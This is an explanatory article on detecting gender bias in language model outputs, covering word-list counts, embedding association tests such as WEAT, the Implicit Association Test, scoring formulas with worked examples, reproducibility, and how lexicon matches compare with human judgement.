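# Word lists and embedding association tests for detecting gender bias in language model outputs

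## What is measured: gendered text, word lists and word vectors

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model describes, represents or treats people by gender. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, and they also learn the stereotypes in it. Researchers have for years used two families of automatic methods to detect this bias. One compares generated text with lists of gendered or stereotyped words. The other represents words or sentences as lists of numbers and measures how close they are to male and female terms.

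Suppose a model writes these two (invented) sentences about an engineer:

> The engineer finished her report and sent it to the client.

> The engineer was a warm, caring woman who kept the whole office cheerful.

The first sentence only mentions a woman. The second describes her through traits people stereotypically expect of women and leaves out her work. Most readers would notice the difference, but a program needs a rule to detect it. A search for female words picks out both sentences, because "her" and "woman" both count as female words. A search for words about warmth picks out only the second, but it would also pick out "The engineer was a warm, caring man". Bias is a pattern over many outputs, so no single sentence can establish it. A tester has to show that the model writes the second kind of sentence more often about women than about men when everything else in the request stays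 the same.

### Three things called gender bias

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviews 304 papers and criticizes many of them for defining gender bias narrowly, covering only one of the several ways it appears in language. The survey separates representational harms, which concern how a group appears in text, from allocational harms, which concern who gets a job or a service. Representational harms include under-representation and stereotyping, so a tester may be looking for unequal mention, stereotyped description, or unequal treatment in a decision, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

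Unequal mention is the easiest to count. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character in a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations, and inferred the character's gender from the name. By this count the models favoured women, who made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. But the order of the occupations still reflected stereotypes. When Chen and colleagues ranked them from most male to most female, each model's ranking agreed more closely with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than with the job's actual share of men in the US workforce.

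GPT-2 XL, a much older model, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of female protagonists in newer models' stories comes from the later practice of training chatbots on human examples and feedback. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Stereotyped description concerns what a text attributes to the people it mentions. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) recounts Lucy and Bamman's finding that stories by GPT-3, a model from 2020, described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. The differences in recent models look subtler. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using requests that differed only in whether the child was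 a daughter or a son. Words of agency (roughly, ambition and assertion) were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, and words of communion (care and belonging) were 6.7% less frequent. Both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of the stories for daughters and for sons, so the difference is one of emphasis. Because the counts cover every character in a story, they describe the story's language as a whole more than its main character.

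Unequal treatment in a decision is another kind of bias. Chen and colleagues summarise two studies of it from 2024. Nghiem and colleagues had models choose the best candidates for 40 occupations from lists of names, and found a preference for white male names. An and colleagues varied the applicant's name in a hiring request and found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, especially men. A model's answer in such a test can be just a name or a single word of acceptance, with no adjective for a word list to match. The tester finds the bias by comparing outcomes across applicants.

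### Word lists

A lexicon, or word list, is a fixed list of words that a program compares with a text. Some lexicons also give each word a score. The simplest method counts how many words in the text appear on the list and divides by the length of the text.

The word list determines what a count measures. Some words carry gender in their definition, which linguists call lexical gender; Stańczak and Augenstein give "father" and "waitress" as examples. Words such as "she" and "mother", which refer to gender without implying a stereotype, are neutral gendered terms. Counting these terms measures how often a text mentions each gender. A trait lexicon contains words for traits stereotyped as male or female, such as "assertive" or "warm", and is used to measure how a text describes people.

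Different word lists can give very different results for the two sentences about the engineer. A list of female words matches one of the eleven words in the first sentence and one of the thirteen in the second, so the harmless first sentence scores as slightly more gendered. A trait lexicon that contains "warm", "caring" and "cheerful" matches no words in the first sentence and three in the second. Anyone using word lists always risks mistaking neutral gendered terms for evidence of stereotyping.

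Word lists also miss some biased statements. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of how researchers measure and reduce bias, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out that a biased statement can consist entirely of words that look harmless individually. For example, most trait lexicons would not flag "She did the accounts surprisingly well."

### Word vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word or a sentence. A program learns the numbers from text so that words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A static embedding gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence, so "nurse" has the same vector in "the nurse sat down" and "to nurse a grudge". A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "nurse" would get different vectors. Today's language models compute contextual embeddings.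 Static embeddings matter mainly because researchers designed the first association tests for them and later tests kept the formula.

The usual measure of how related two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how it works. Let "man" be (4, 3) and "woman" be (3, 4), each of length 5, and let "doctor" be (2, 0), of length 2. For "doctor" and "man" the top is 2×4 + 0×3 = 8 and the bottom is 2×5 = 10, which gives 0.8. For "doctor" and "woman" it is 6 over 10, or 0.6. Adding "nurse" at (0,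 2) completes the picture:

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| nurse | (0, 2) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

In these invented numbers, "doctor" leans male and "nurse" leans female. Doubling the vector for "doctor" to (4, 0) would not change this, since only direction counts. Gallegos and colleagues also use "doctor" and "man" to explain that in an unbiased embedding, "doctor" would be about equally similar to the terms for either group.

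High similarity between two word vectors can reflect the words' meanings rather than prejudice, as with "mother" and "woman". A single pair of words is also weak evidence, so the standard tests average over sets of words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how similar two sets of target words, such as male and female names, are to two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) does the same with vectors of whole sentences.

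Embedding tests also depend on word lists, because someone has to choose those four sets. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of words can strongly affect the score. Muthukumarana and colleagues took WEAT's career and family lists and counted how often the words appeared in their bedtime stories, with mixed success. Family words were 3.7% less frequent in the stories for sons, but career words appeared only 320 times in the whole collection, and three models never used one. Gallegos and colleagues also describe a hybrid method, in which a program scores generated text word by word using a lexicon whose gender scores come from static embeddings. Both families of methods therefore use word lists, but one counts words and the other compares vectors.

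### The psychological test behind the vector tests

WEAT imitates the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The IAT infers associations from how fast people sort paired concepts. In the version about gender and careers, a person sits at a screen and sorts words with two keys, one for the left and one for the right. Salles, Awad and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias Among Health Care Professionals and Surgeons*, list the names: Ben, John, Daniel, Paul and Jeffrey for men, Julia, Michelle, Anna, Emily and Rebecca for women. The other words include "salary" for career and "children" for family, according to *Does National Context Matter When Women Surpass Their Partner in Status?*

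The standard form has seven blocks:

1. The person sorts names only, say male to the left and female to the right.
2. The person sorts career and family words only.
3. Both tasks run together, with male names and career words on one key and female names and family words on the other.
4. The same combined task continues, usually for longer.
5. The person sorts names only again, with the sides switched.
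6. The combined task returns with the new pairing, so that female names now share a key with career words and male names with family words.
7. That pairing continues, again for longer.

Some people do the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice does not favour either one. The score, called *D*, is the difference between the average reaction times in the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the person's reaction times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds when male and career are paired and 820 when female and career are paired, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a *D* of 0.4. *D* ranges from −2 to 2, and zero means the person was equally fast in both pairings.

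An IAT score of 0.4 is typical. Salles and colleagues analysed the records of 42,991 health workers and found a mean of 0.41; for 910,887 other people it was 0.37. The test-takers had also answered direct questions about how strongly they associate career and family with men and women. Male and female health workers gave nearly identical answers to those questions, but the women scored higher than the men on the IAT (0.44 against 0.31), so the IAT evidently measured something that the direct questions did not.

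Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend reading "implicit" as "indirectly measured", a property of the test, and warn against treating it as a synonym for "unconscious". The person taking the test is only asked to sort words. Greenwald and colleagues also report an average correlation of .50 between two sittings of the test, which they consider adequate for comparing groups but too low for judging a person from a single sitting. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, calculated this imprecision for the race version of the test. Around a *D* score of 0.35, which the test's public website once labelled a moderate bias, the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68, or from practically no bias to a strong one.

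The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) keeps the names and paired categories of the Implicit Association Test, but it has no human participants and measures cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time.

### What the tester can see

A tester's access to the model determines which of these methods they can use. Anyone with a chatbot account can see the output text. For some models, testers can also see token probabilities, the likelihood that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The deepest level of access is to the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes text. Contextual embeddings come from these vectors. Reading them normally requires a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. A closed model is one whose users can see its output but not its internals.

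Gallegos and colleagues divide bias metrics along the same lines:

| What the tester needs | Class of metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | Generated text-based | How often listed words occur in stories about women and about men |
| Token probabilities | Probability-based | How likely "he" and "she" are after "The engineer said that" |
| Hidden states | Embedding-based | How similar "doctor" is to "man" and to "woman" |

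They further split the text-based class into metrics that compare which words accompany male and female terms, metrics that have a second model classify the output (as toxic, for instance), and metrics that use a lexicon. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2024) adopted this division in *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models*, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses much the same one. Both surveys recommend text-based metrics for closed models, where there is little alternative. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them the most reliable of the three classes in general, because they assess what the model writes.

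Studies often combine levels. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) used open models to record both the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" and the share of answers in which a model picked a gendered option. It treats the probabilities as a measure of implicit bias and the chosen answers as a measure of explicit bias. This use of "implicit" is unrelated to reaction times or WEAT, and the word's meaning varies throughout the literature.

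In their study of bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues could count words in the output of all 16 models, including GPT and Claude, but they examined hidden states only in a small open Llama model. From those states they could easily tell whether the request had mentioned a daughter or a son. However, swapping the relevant vectors between the two kinds of request shifted the rates of agency and communion words no more reliably than random changes of the same size did. Finding gender in the model's vectors did not explain the difference in its stories, though the test hardly rules out a causal link, since it covered only one small model and made the swap at a single position in the request.

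A tester can pass a closed model's output through an open model and compare the open model's embeddings of that text, but the associations in those embeddings may come from the open model itself.

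## Counting listed words in generated text

The simplest form of counting listed words avoids that problem because it needs no second model. The counting is easy, but it is harder to decide what to ask the model and which words to list, and to tell a real difference from chance.

### From prompt to score

The tester starts with prompts that are identical except for the gender of the person in them. For example, the bedtime-story study by Muthukumarana and colleagues used a template that asked for an English story of 100 to 200 words with one main character and a clear moral. The prompts differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son, who was telling the story (12 roles, such as a grandmother or an uncle), and which of 35 countries the family came from.

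Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text each time, and the tester has to sample several. Muthukumarana and colleagues requested five stories for every combination, 67,200 in all. They set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 0.85. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often.

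Next, a program splits the text into words and looks for each one on the list. Looking only for exact matches would miss many of them. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) searched 8,992 human-written letters and needed search patterns that also caught forms such as "she's" and "mothers!". Many lists contain word stems, so one entry covers "support", "supported" and "supportive". Muthukumarana and colleagues also matched whole phrases and excluded negated words, so "not brave" would not count as "brave".

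Longer texts contain more matches, so the tester divides by length:

rate = 1,000 × (number of matches / number of words)

Words of agency occurred 32.14 times per 1,000 tokens in the stories for daughters and 34.88 times in those for sons. The rate for sons is 1.085 times the rate for daughters, which is the 8.5% difference reported earlier. Researchers often take the logarithm of such a ratio, because doubling and halving then give numbers of equal size (0.69 and −0.69).

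The last step is to test whether chance could explain the difference. A simple way is to shuffle the labels "daughter" and "son" among the stories thousands of times and record how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The tester should shuffle whole stories, because the words within a story depend on each other. Muthukumarana and colleagues instead fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, which compared stories only within the same model, narrator and country. The 95% interval for the agency difference ran from about 7.8% to 9.3%. A tester who tries many lists also needs a stricter threshold, because about one comparison in twenty will pass the usual threshold by chance.

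### A worked example

Suppose a model writes these two (invented) references in response to prompts that differ only in the name:

> Daniel is an ambitious and independent analyst. He led the pricing project and made confident decisions. He is always helpful.

> Emily is a warm and helpful analyst. She led the pricing project and made confident decisions. She is always kind and supportive to her colleagues.

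Let the agentic list contain "ambitious", "independent" and "confident", and the communal list "warm", "helpful", "kind" and "supportive". The counts are then:

| Words counted | Daniel's letter (20 words) | Emily's letter (25 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 2 (10 per 100 words) | 3 (12 per 100 words) |
| Agentic words | 3 (15 per 100 words) | 1 (4 per 100 words) |
| Communal words | 1 (5 per 100 words) | 4 (16 per 100 words) |

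The pronoun rates are almost the same, but the agentic rate is 3.75 times as high in Daniel's letter. Many studies report an odds ratio instead. Daniel's letter has three agentic words for every communal word, and Emily's has one agentic word for every four communal words, so the odds ratio is (3/1) / (1/4) = 12. A value of 1 would mean the letters have the same ratio of agentic to communal words.

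An odds ratio is zero or undefined when one of the counts is zero, so testers often add 1 to each count. This is called smoothing, and here it gives (4/2) / (2/5) = 5. This small adjustment cuts the result by more than half, which shows that nine matched words can support only a very rough estimate.

The model might also call Emily ambitious on the next attempt, so the tester needs many pairs of letters. With 100 pairs, the tester could count how often the man's letter has the higher agentic rate. If the name made no difference, a split of 65 to 35 or wider would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such experiments.

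### Gendered terms and the words around them

The simplest list contains only neutral gendered terms. A tester can divide the number of male terms by the number of female terms, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) does, or use the terms to assign a gender to the person in each text. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms to assign genders in German descriptions of an unspecified person, and accepts the result only if a language model assigns the same gender. Of the eight models tested, four described mostly women and four mostly men. Claude 3 Haiku described women 93% of the time.

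The co-occurrence score goes further and measures which other words appear near gendered terms. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, defined it in two steps:

P(w|g) = [c(w, g) / Σ c(wᵢ, g)] / [c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ)]

bias(w) = log( P(w|f) / P(w|m) )

Here c(w, g) is the number of times the word w occurs near a term for gender g, c(g) is the number of such terms, and the sums run over all words in the text. The formula generalizes to any two sets of terms, A1 and A2, as log P(w|A1)/P(w|A2). "Near" can mean within ten words on either side. Bordia and Bowman also tried an unlimited window in which the weight falls by 5% with each further word of distance.

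Suppose "caring" accounts for 30 of every 10,000 words near female terms and 10 of every 10,000 near male terms. If the text contains equally many male and female terms, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and the positive sign means that the word is more strongly associated with female terms. Because the formula includes c(g), having twice as many male terms as female ones adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every word's score. The score therefore depends on both how often the text mentions women and how it describes them. Gnadt and colleagues avoided this by using the plain probability of a word in the outputs for each gender.

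Bordia and Bowman trained a separate small recurrent network, an older type of model than those used in today's chatbots, on each of three text collections. In all three cases, the average size of the score was lower in the generated text than in the training text (0.51 against 0.72 for a collection of news articles). By this measure, the networks reproduced the bias in their training text without amplifying it.

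In the German output of the eight newer models that Gnadt and colleagues studied, words about football were associated more with men, and words about art and fashion more with women. The researchers identified these themes from the most strongly associated words and did not test them statistically. Some of those words appeared because of the names in the prompts, since a name like "Greta" can lead a model to write about a famous person.

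### The HONEST score

Some lists contain insults. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, combined 15 sentence openings, such as "X dreams of being a", with 28 terms for people, half of them male and half female. This gave 420 prompts in each of six languages. They then checked the completions against HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. For a set of prompts T and the K likeliest completions of each, the score is the share of completions that are hurtful:

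HONEST = (number of completions with a word in HurtLex) / (|T| × K)

With K = 20, the English GPT-2 scored 13% and the English BERT-base, an older kind of model that fills in a blank, scored 3.55%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-2 because it could write several words where BERT wrote one, which gave it more chances to match a listed word.

The formula also doesn't compare men with women, so a model that insulted everyone equally would get a high score without any gender bias. The evidence of bias comes from comparing completions about women with those about men. Words from HurtLex's prostitution category appeared in 9.36% of English GPT-2's completions about women and in 2.5% of those about men. Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that HurtLex is uneven. Its Italian part, for instance, has the male form "buffone" (clown) but lacks the female "buffona", so the count misses some insults to women.

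Gnadt and colleagues later translated the HONEST openings into German as part of their tests. They scored the output with a toxicity classifier instead of HurtLex and found very little toxic text from any of their eight models. Although the two measures differ, looking for open insults no longer seems to be a good way to detect gender bias in chatbots, and most recent word-list studies count words for traits instead.

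### Trait lexicons and graded lexicons

The trait lists come from psychology. In 1974 Sandra Bem published an inventory of 60 traits on which people rate themselves. Student judges had rated 20 of them, such as "assertive", as more desirable in a man and 20, such as "warm", as more desirable in a woman. The other 20 were neutral. In 2011 Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay studied job advertisements using a list of this kind, with 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries, mostly word stems.

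*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) summarises what researchers found when they applied such lists to human writing. Gaucher's team found more masculine wording in advertisements for male-dominated fields, and in 2009 Juan Madera and colleagues found that letters of recommendation described women in more communal terms and men in more agentic ones. A tester who runs these lists on a model's output is therefore looking for a pattern already found in human writing.

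Other lists are broader. LIWC-22, a commercial program widely used in psychology, sorts words into more than 100 categories and reports the share of a text's words in each. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) applies it to job advertisements and treats words in the power and achievement categories as signs of agentic language.

A graded lexicon gives each word a score instead of a simple yes or no. Jenna Cryan and colleagues built one in 2020 by asking online workers how masculine or feminine common adjectives seemed to them, then training a model to predict scores for the rest. The simplest way to score a text with such a lexicon is to average over the matched words:

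score = (sum of the scores of all matched words) / (number of matched words)

Suppose a graded lexicon gives masculine words positive scores and feminine words negative ones: "ambitious" +0.6, "confident" +0.5, "independent" +0.4, "helpful" −0.3, "kind" −0.5, "supportive" −0.6 and "warm" −0.7. Daniel's letter then averages 1.2 / 4 = +0.30 and Emily's −1.6 / 5 = −0.32. Graded scores can separate mild words from strong ones, but the result then depends on the exact scores as well as the choice of words.

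### An early comparison of four models

In March 2024 Soundararajan and Delany, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*, compared ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They took 299 adjectives from Cryan's lexicon, about half of them masculine, and asked each model for a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman with each adjective. This gave 598 sentences per model. They then looked for gendered adjectives that the model had added of its own accord, and calculated the odds of finding one in a sentence about a man relative to a sentence about a woman:

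| Added adjectives | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Feminine | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A model that follows stereotypes would have a number above 1 for masculine adjectives and below 1 for feminine ones. Soundararajan and Delany conclude that all four models tend to add adjectives that match the person's gender, but only ChatGPT 4 meets both conditions, and it barely does. ChatGPT 3.5 added masculine adjectives more often to sentences about women than to sentences about men.

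The samples are also too small to distinguish these ratios from chance. If the sentences are independent, chance alone can easily produce ratios between about 0.73 and 1.38 from 299 sentences about each gender, and all eight ratios fall in that range. A second analysis compared the adjectives each model used more often for one gender with the lexicon's labels. Typically about half matched, which is roughly what random labels would give. The word counts therefore provide little support for the study's ranking of the models, which lists ChatGPT 4 and Llama 2 13B as the least biased.

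Reading the sentences showed that Llama 2 13B sometimes wrote "handsome" when the prompt required "pretty" in a sentence about a man.

### Recent results

Later studies used far more text. In model-generated bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues found larger differences with narrower lists than with the general agency and communion lists. Words for high assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent in the stories for sons and words for high ability 13% more frequent, while words for high sociability were 14.4% less frequent. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between agency and communion words shifted towards agency in the stories for sons, clearly so in 14 of them. In Gemma 3 12B this was because the stories for sons had more agency words, while in GPT-4.1 they had fewer communion words and almost the same frequency of agency words.

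Persuasive messages show a related pattern. Islam (2026, *Who Gets Which Message?*) had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large) write short messages about energy policy to men and women of various ages. In the first set of messages, the odds ratio for agentic words was about 4 for GPT-4o and Mistral Large but 1.44 for Llama. Islam considers these ratios unstable because each model wrote only eight messages to each gender.

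In the second set, which had 220 messages to each gender per model, Islam also compared words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", with hedges, such as "might" and "could". The score is (certain − hedged) / (certain + hedged), so it runs from −1 (all hedges) to 1 (all words of certainty). All three models used relatively more hedges in messages to women. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 in messages to men and −0.19 in messages to women, and the other two models showed gaps of about the same size. Most trait lists would not include these everyday words.

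Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found no such pattern in the traits described in German résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, they combined 30 real job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3 write a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Using lists of agentic and communal words, they found no consistent difference between the résumés for men and women.

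Leininger and colleagues nevertheless found gender differences in the résumés after removing the names and neutralising gendered word endings. A simple classifier trained on the remaining words identified the gender of the original name in 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. "Fachkraft" would not appear on a list of feminine traits, and it is not obvious that this difference harms anyone. But it shows that a null result from a trait lexicon applies only to the words in that lexicon.

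Counts of pronouns depend heavily on the prompt. *Neutrality Bites* asked six models 23,800 times to finish a short story about a talking animal. A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and it agreed closely with the researchers' labels on a sample of 200 stories. The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories, female in 2.2%, and had no gender in the rest. When 1,327 people completed almost the same story, 39.9% made the animal male and 13.4% made it female.

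These models wrote almost no female animals, yet Chen and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found that recent models favour women when the character is a person with an occupation. A pronoun count from one kind of story is therefore weak evidence of gender bias in another. The developers may have corrected the models for occupations, which researchers test often, but not for animals.

Word counts can also disagree with a model's answers to questions about gender. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on sexism and also had them write reference letters, a task Wan and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used word lists to compare the letters for men with those for women. The correlation between sexism in the answers and gender differences in the letters was, if anything, negative.

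### Can someone else repeat the result?

The same text, list and matching rules always give the same score, whereas a human rater may judge a letter differently on another day, and a company can change an online toxicity classifier without notice. However, everything before the scoring, from the prompt to the choice of list, can change the result.

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) showed that sampling settings can substantially change measured bias. They had GPT-2 complete sentences about men and women and divided the average toxicity for women by the average for men. With prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, the ratio was 1.07 when the model added 10 tokens and 1.43 when it added 50. With the HONEST prompts, the same change in length lowered the ratio slightly, from 1.27 to 1.23.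 Temperature also affected the result. With 10 tokens, the completions about men were more toxic at a temperature of 0.6, but those about women were more toxic at 1.0.

The ratio also depended on the scoring tool. VADER, which rates sentiment with a graded word list, gave 1.03, slightly in favour of women, while a neural classifier gave 0.94 for the same kind of text.

Akyürek and colleagues measured toxicity and sentiment in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so their numbers do not apply directly to counts of gendered words in newer models. In *Neutrality Bites*, temperature had no major effect on the pronouns, but the choice of model did. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories, the highest share of the six models, and its pronouns differed from those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

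Model updates make it hard to repeat a study. Soundararajan and Delany requested ChatGPT 4 under the name "gpt-4-turbo-preview", which at the time pointed to a version from January 2024. A developer can point such a name to a newer version at any time, so the same request may later reach a different model. Soundararajan and Delany recorded the exact version and published their sentences, so others can still check the counts.

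The choice of word list can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Psychologists often treat sociability and morality as two parts of warmth, but in Muthukumarana and colleagues' stories, sociability words were less frequent for sons and morality words were 1.7% more frequent. A list that combined the two would show a smaller difference than a list of sociability words alone.

A lexicon's name may not be enough to identify the word list used. Soundararajan and Delany found that the published version of Cryan's lexicon contained words that were not adjectives and lacked some common ones. They used a cleaned version with 3,520 words and a separate set of 299 words taken from a figure in the original paper.

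Small differences in how studies calculate scores also cause problems. In Bordia and Bowman's co-occurrence score, a positive number indicates a female association, but in the version that *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) uses, it indicates a male one. Gnadt and colleagues scored every word that occurred at least twice, while *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* requires more than 20 occurrences near gendered terms, which removes many extreme scores that come from rare words. Islam gives 2.47 as the result of an example calculation of the smoothed odds ratio, but the printed formula gives 2.93. Published code would show which calculation a study used.

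To check the scoring, a second team needs the generated texts, the exact list and the matching code. To repeat the whole experiment, it also needs:

- the full prompts and the number of outputs for each
- the exact model version and the dates of the requests
- the temperature, the length limit and any other sampling settings
- the rules for retrying and discarding outputs

Discarding refusals can hide part of the bias if a model refuses more often for one gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues' program repeated a request up to three times when a story had the wrong length, and they later discarded 4,327 outputs, including refusals and empty files.

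Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, settings and scoring tools side by side, with human ratings for a sample, which lets readers see whether a finding holds beyond one setup. Researchers can't change some settings in closed models. Leininger and colleagues could choose how many candidate tokens Qwen samples from at each step, but that number is fixed in Gemini, and GPT-4o-mini offers no control over it. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody can generate new text from it, so others can check only the published outputs.

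## How word lists compare with human judgement

A word count is repeatable, but it can misjudge a text because the program matches words without interpreting the sentence. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking people to label texts as biased or unbiased and comparing the labels with the list's matches. Word lists have usually agreed with people less well than trained classifiers have. However, some of the lists' errors matter less when a tester compares texts about women with otherwise similar texts about men.

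### Three kinds of listed word

Some word-list matches are better evidence of bias than others. "Mother" is a neutral gendered term, which only states a person's gender. "Chairman" is exclusionary because it gives a masculine name to a job that anyone can hold. "Supportive" is a trait word, which indicates stereotyping only if a model uses it more for one gender than for the other.

Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, sorted types of biased language by the most practical way to detect them. They recommended lexicons only for words with a gendered part, such as "chairman" and joke coinages like "man-tini". For stereotypes, sexist remarks and pronouns that assume a gender, they recommended classifiers trained on labelled sentences. One of their examples of a stereotype shows why. It comes first here, followed by an invented sentence of the same length:

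> Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaigns.

> The senators brought their wives to the ceremony last night.

The first sentence assumes that senators are men and that a wife's role is to help her husband's career. The second reports who came to an event. A list of gendered nouns finds one match in ten words in each sentence, so it gives them the same score. A trait lexicon that includes the stem "support" would distinguish them, but it would also flag "Senators need their donors to support them", which has nothing to do with gender.

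Pronouns cause the same problem, because whether a sentence is biased can depend on whom its pronoun refers to. Doughman and Khreich searched the web for sentences in which a gendered pronoun followed an occupation, and nine graduate-level annotators labelled 700 of the results. The annotators' agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work" counts as biased because "his" stands for programmers in general, but "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work" does not, because "his" refers to a particular man. Doughman and Khreich then swapped pronouns to produce more than 3,000 labelled sentences for training classifiers.

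Even words that are exclusionary in form need some context to be judged. Doughman and Khreich also count "policewoman" as exclusionary, but the word excludes nobody when a story uses it for a particular female officer.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a method's flags match the human labels:

precision = (texts flagged and labelled biased) / (all texts flagged)

recall = (texts flagged and labelled biased) / (all texts labelled biased)

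Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed cases. The table below shows the results of applying two short lists to nine sentences. One list contains gender terms ("wives", "boys", "girl", "women", "she") and the other contains trait words ("aggressive", "gentle" and any word beginning with "support"). Four of the sentences are from Doughman and Khreich, the one about yard work is from *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2024), and the other four are invented.

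| Sentence | Biased? | Gender terms | Trait words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaigns. | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| All boys are aggressive. | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest. | Yes | Flagged | |
| They're probably surprised at how smart you are, for a girl. | Yes | Flagged | |
| Emily did the accounts surprisingly well. | Yes | | |
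| The senators brought their wives to the ceremony last night. | No | Flagged | |
| She is outside doing yard work. | No | Flagged | |
| It is wrong to call women too gentle to lead. | No | Flagged | Flagged |
| The manager was supportive of the plan. | No | | Flagged |

The list of gender terms flags seven sentences, four of them correctly, so its precision is 4/7 (57%). It flags four of the five biased sentences, so its recall is 4/5 (80%). The trait list has a precision of 2/4 (50%) and a recall of 2/5 (40%). Flagging only sentences that match both lists raises the precision to 2/3 (67%), with the same recall as the trait list alone.

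Precision also depends on how common biased sentences are. More than half of the sentences in the table are biased, a far higher share than in ordinary text. If the table had ten times as many harmless sentences of the same kinds, the list of gender terms would flag four sentences correctly and 30 wrongly, and its precision would fall to 12%.

Word lists can perform even worse on real text. In *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) collected 11,422 English sentences from the web that contained both a term for a group and a trait linked to that group, such as "French" and "rude". Annotators judged that only 7.7% of the sentences made a generalisation about a group. The rest merely contained both words, as in "My French friends think I am rude". A rule that flagged every such sentence would therefore have a precision of 7.7%.

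That figure may be too pessimistic for gender. Davani and colleagues' examples are mostly nationalities, and their definition covers only statements about a whole group, so it would exclude a reference letter that stereotypes one woman. But they found that the share of generalising sentences varied widely between groups. If the same is true of men and women, false alarms could raise the count more for one gender than the other and create a false difference.

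### Common false alarms

Negation is the simplest cause of false alarms. A word list counts "gentle" in "She was not gentle", even though the sentence denies the trait. A program can ignore words that follow "not", as Muthukumarana and colleagues' program did for the bedtime stories, but such a rule misses the negation in "far from gentle" and "anything but gentle".

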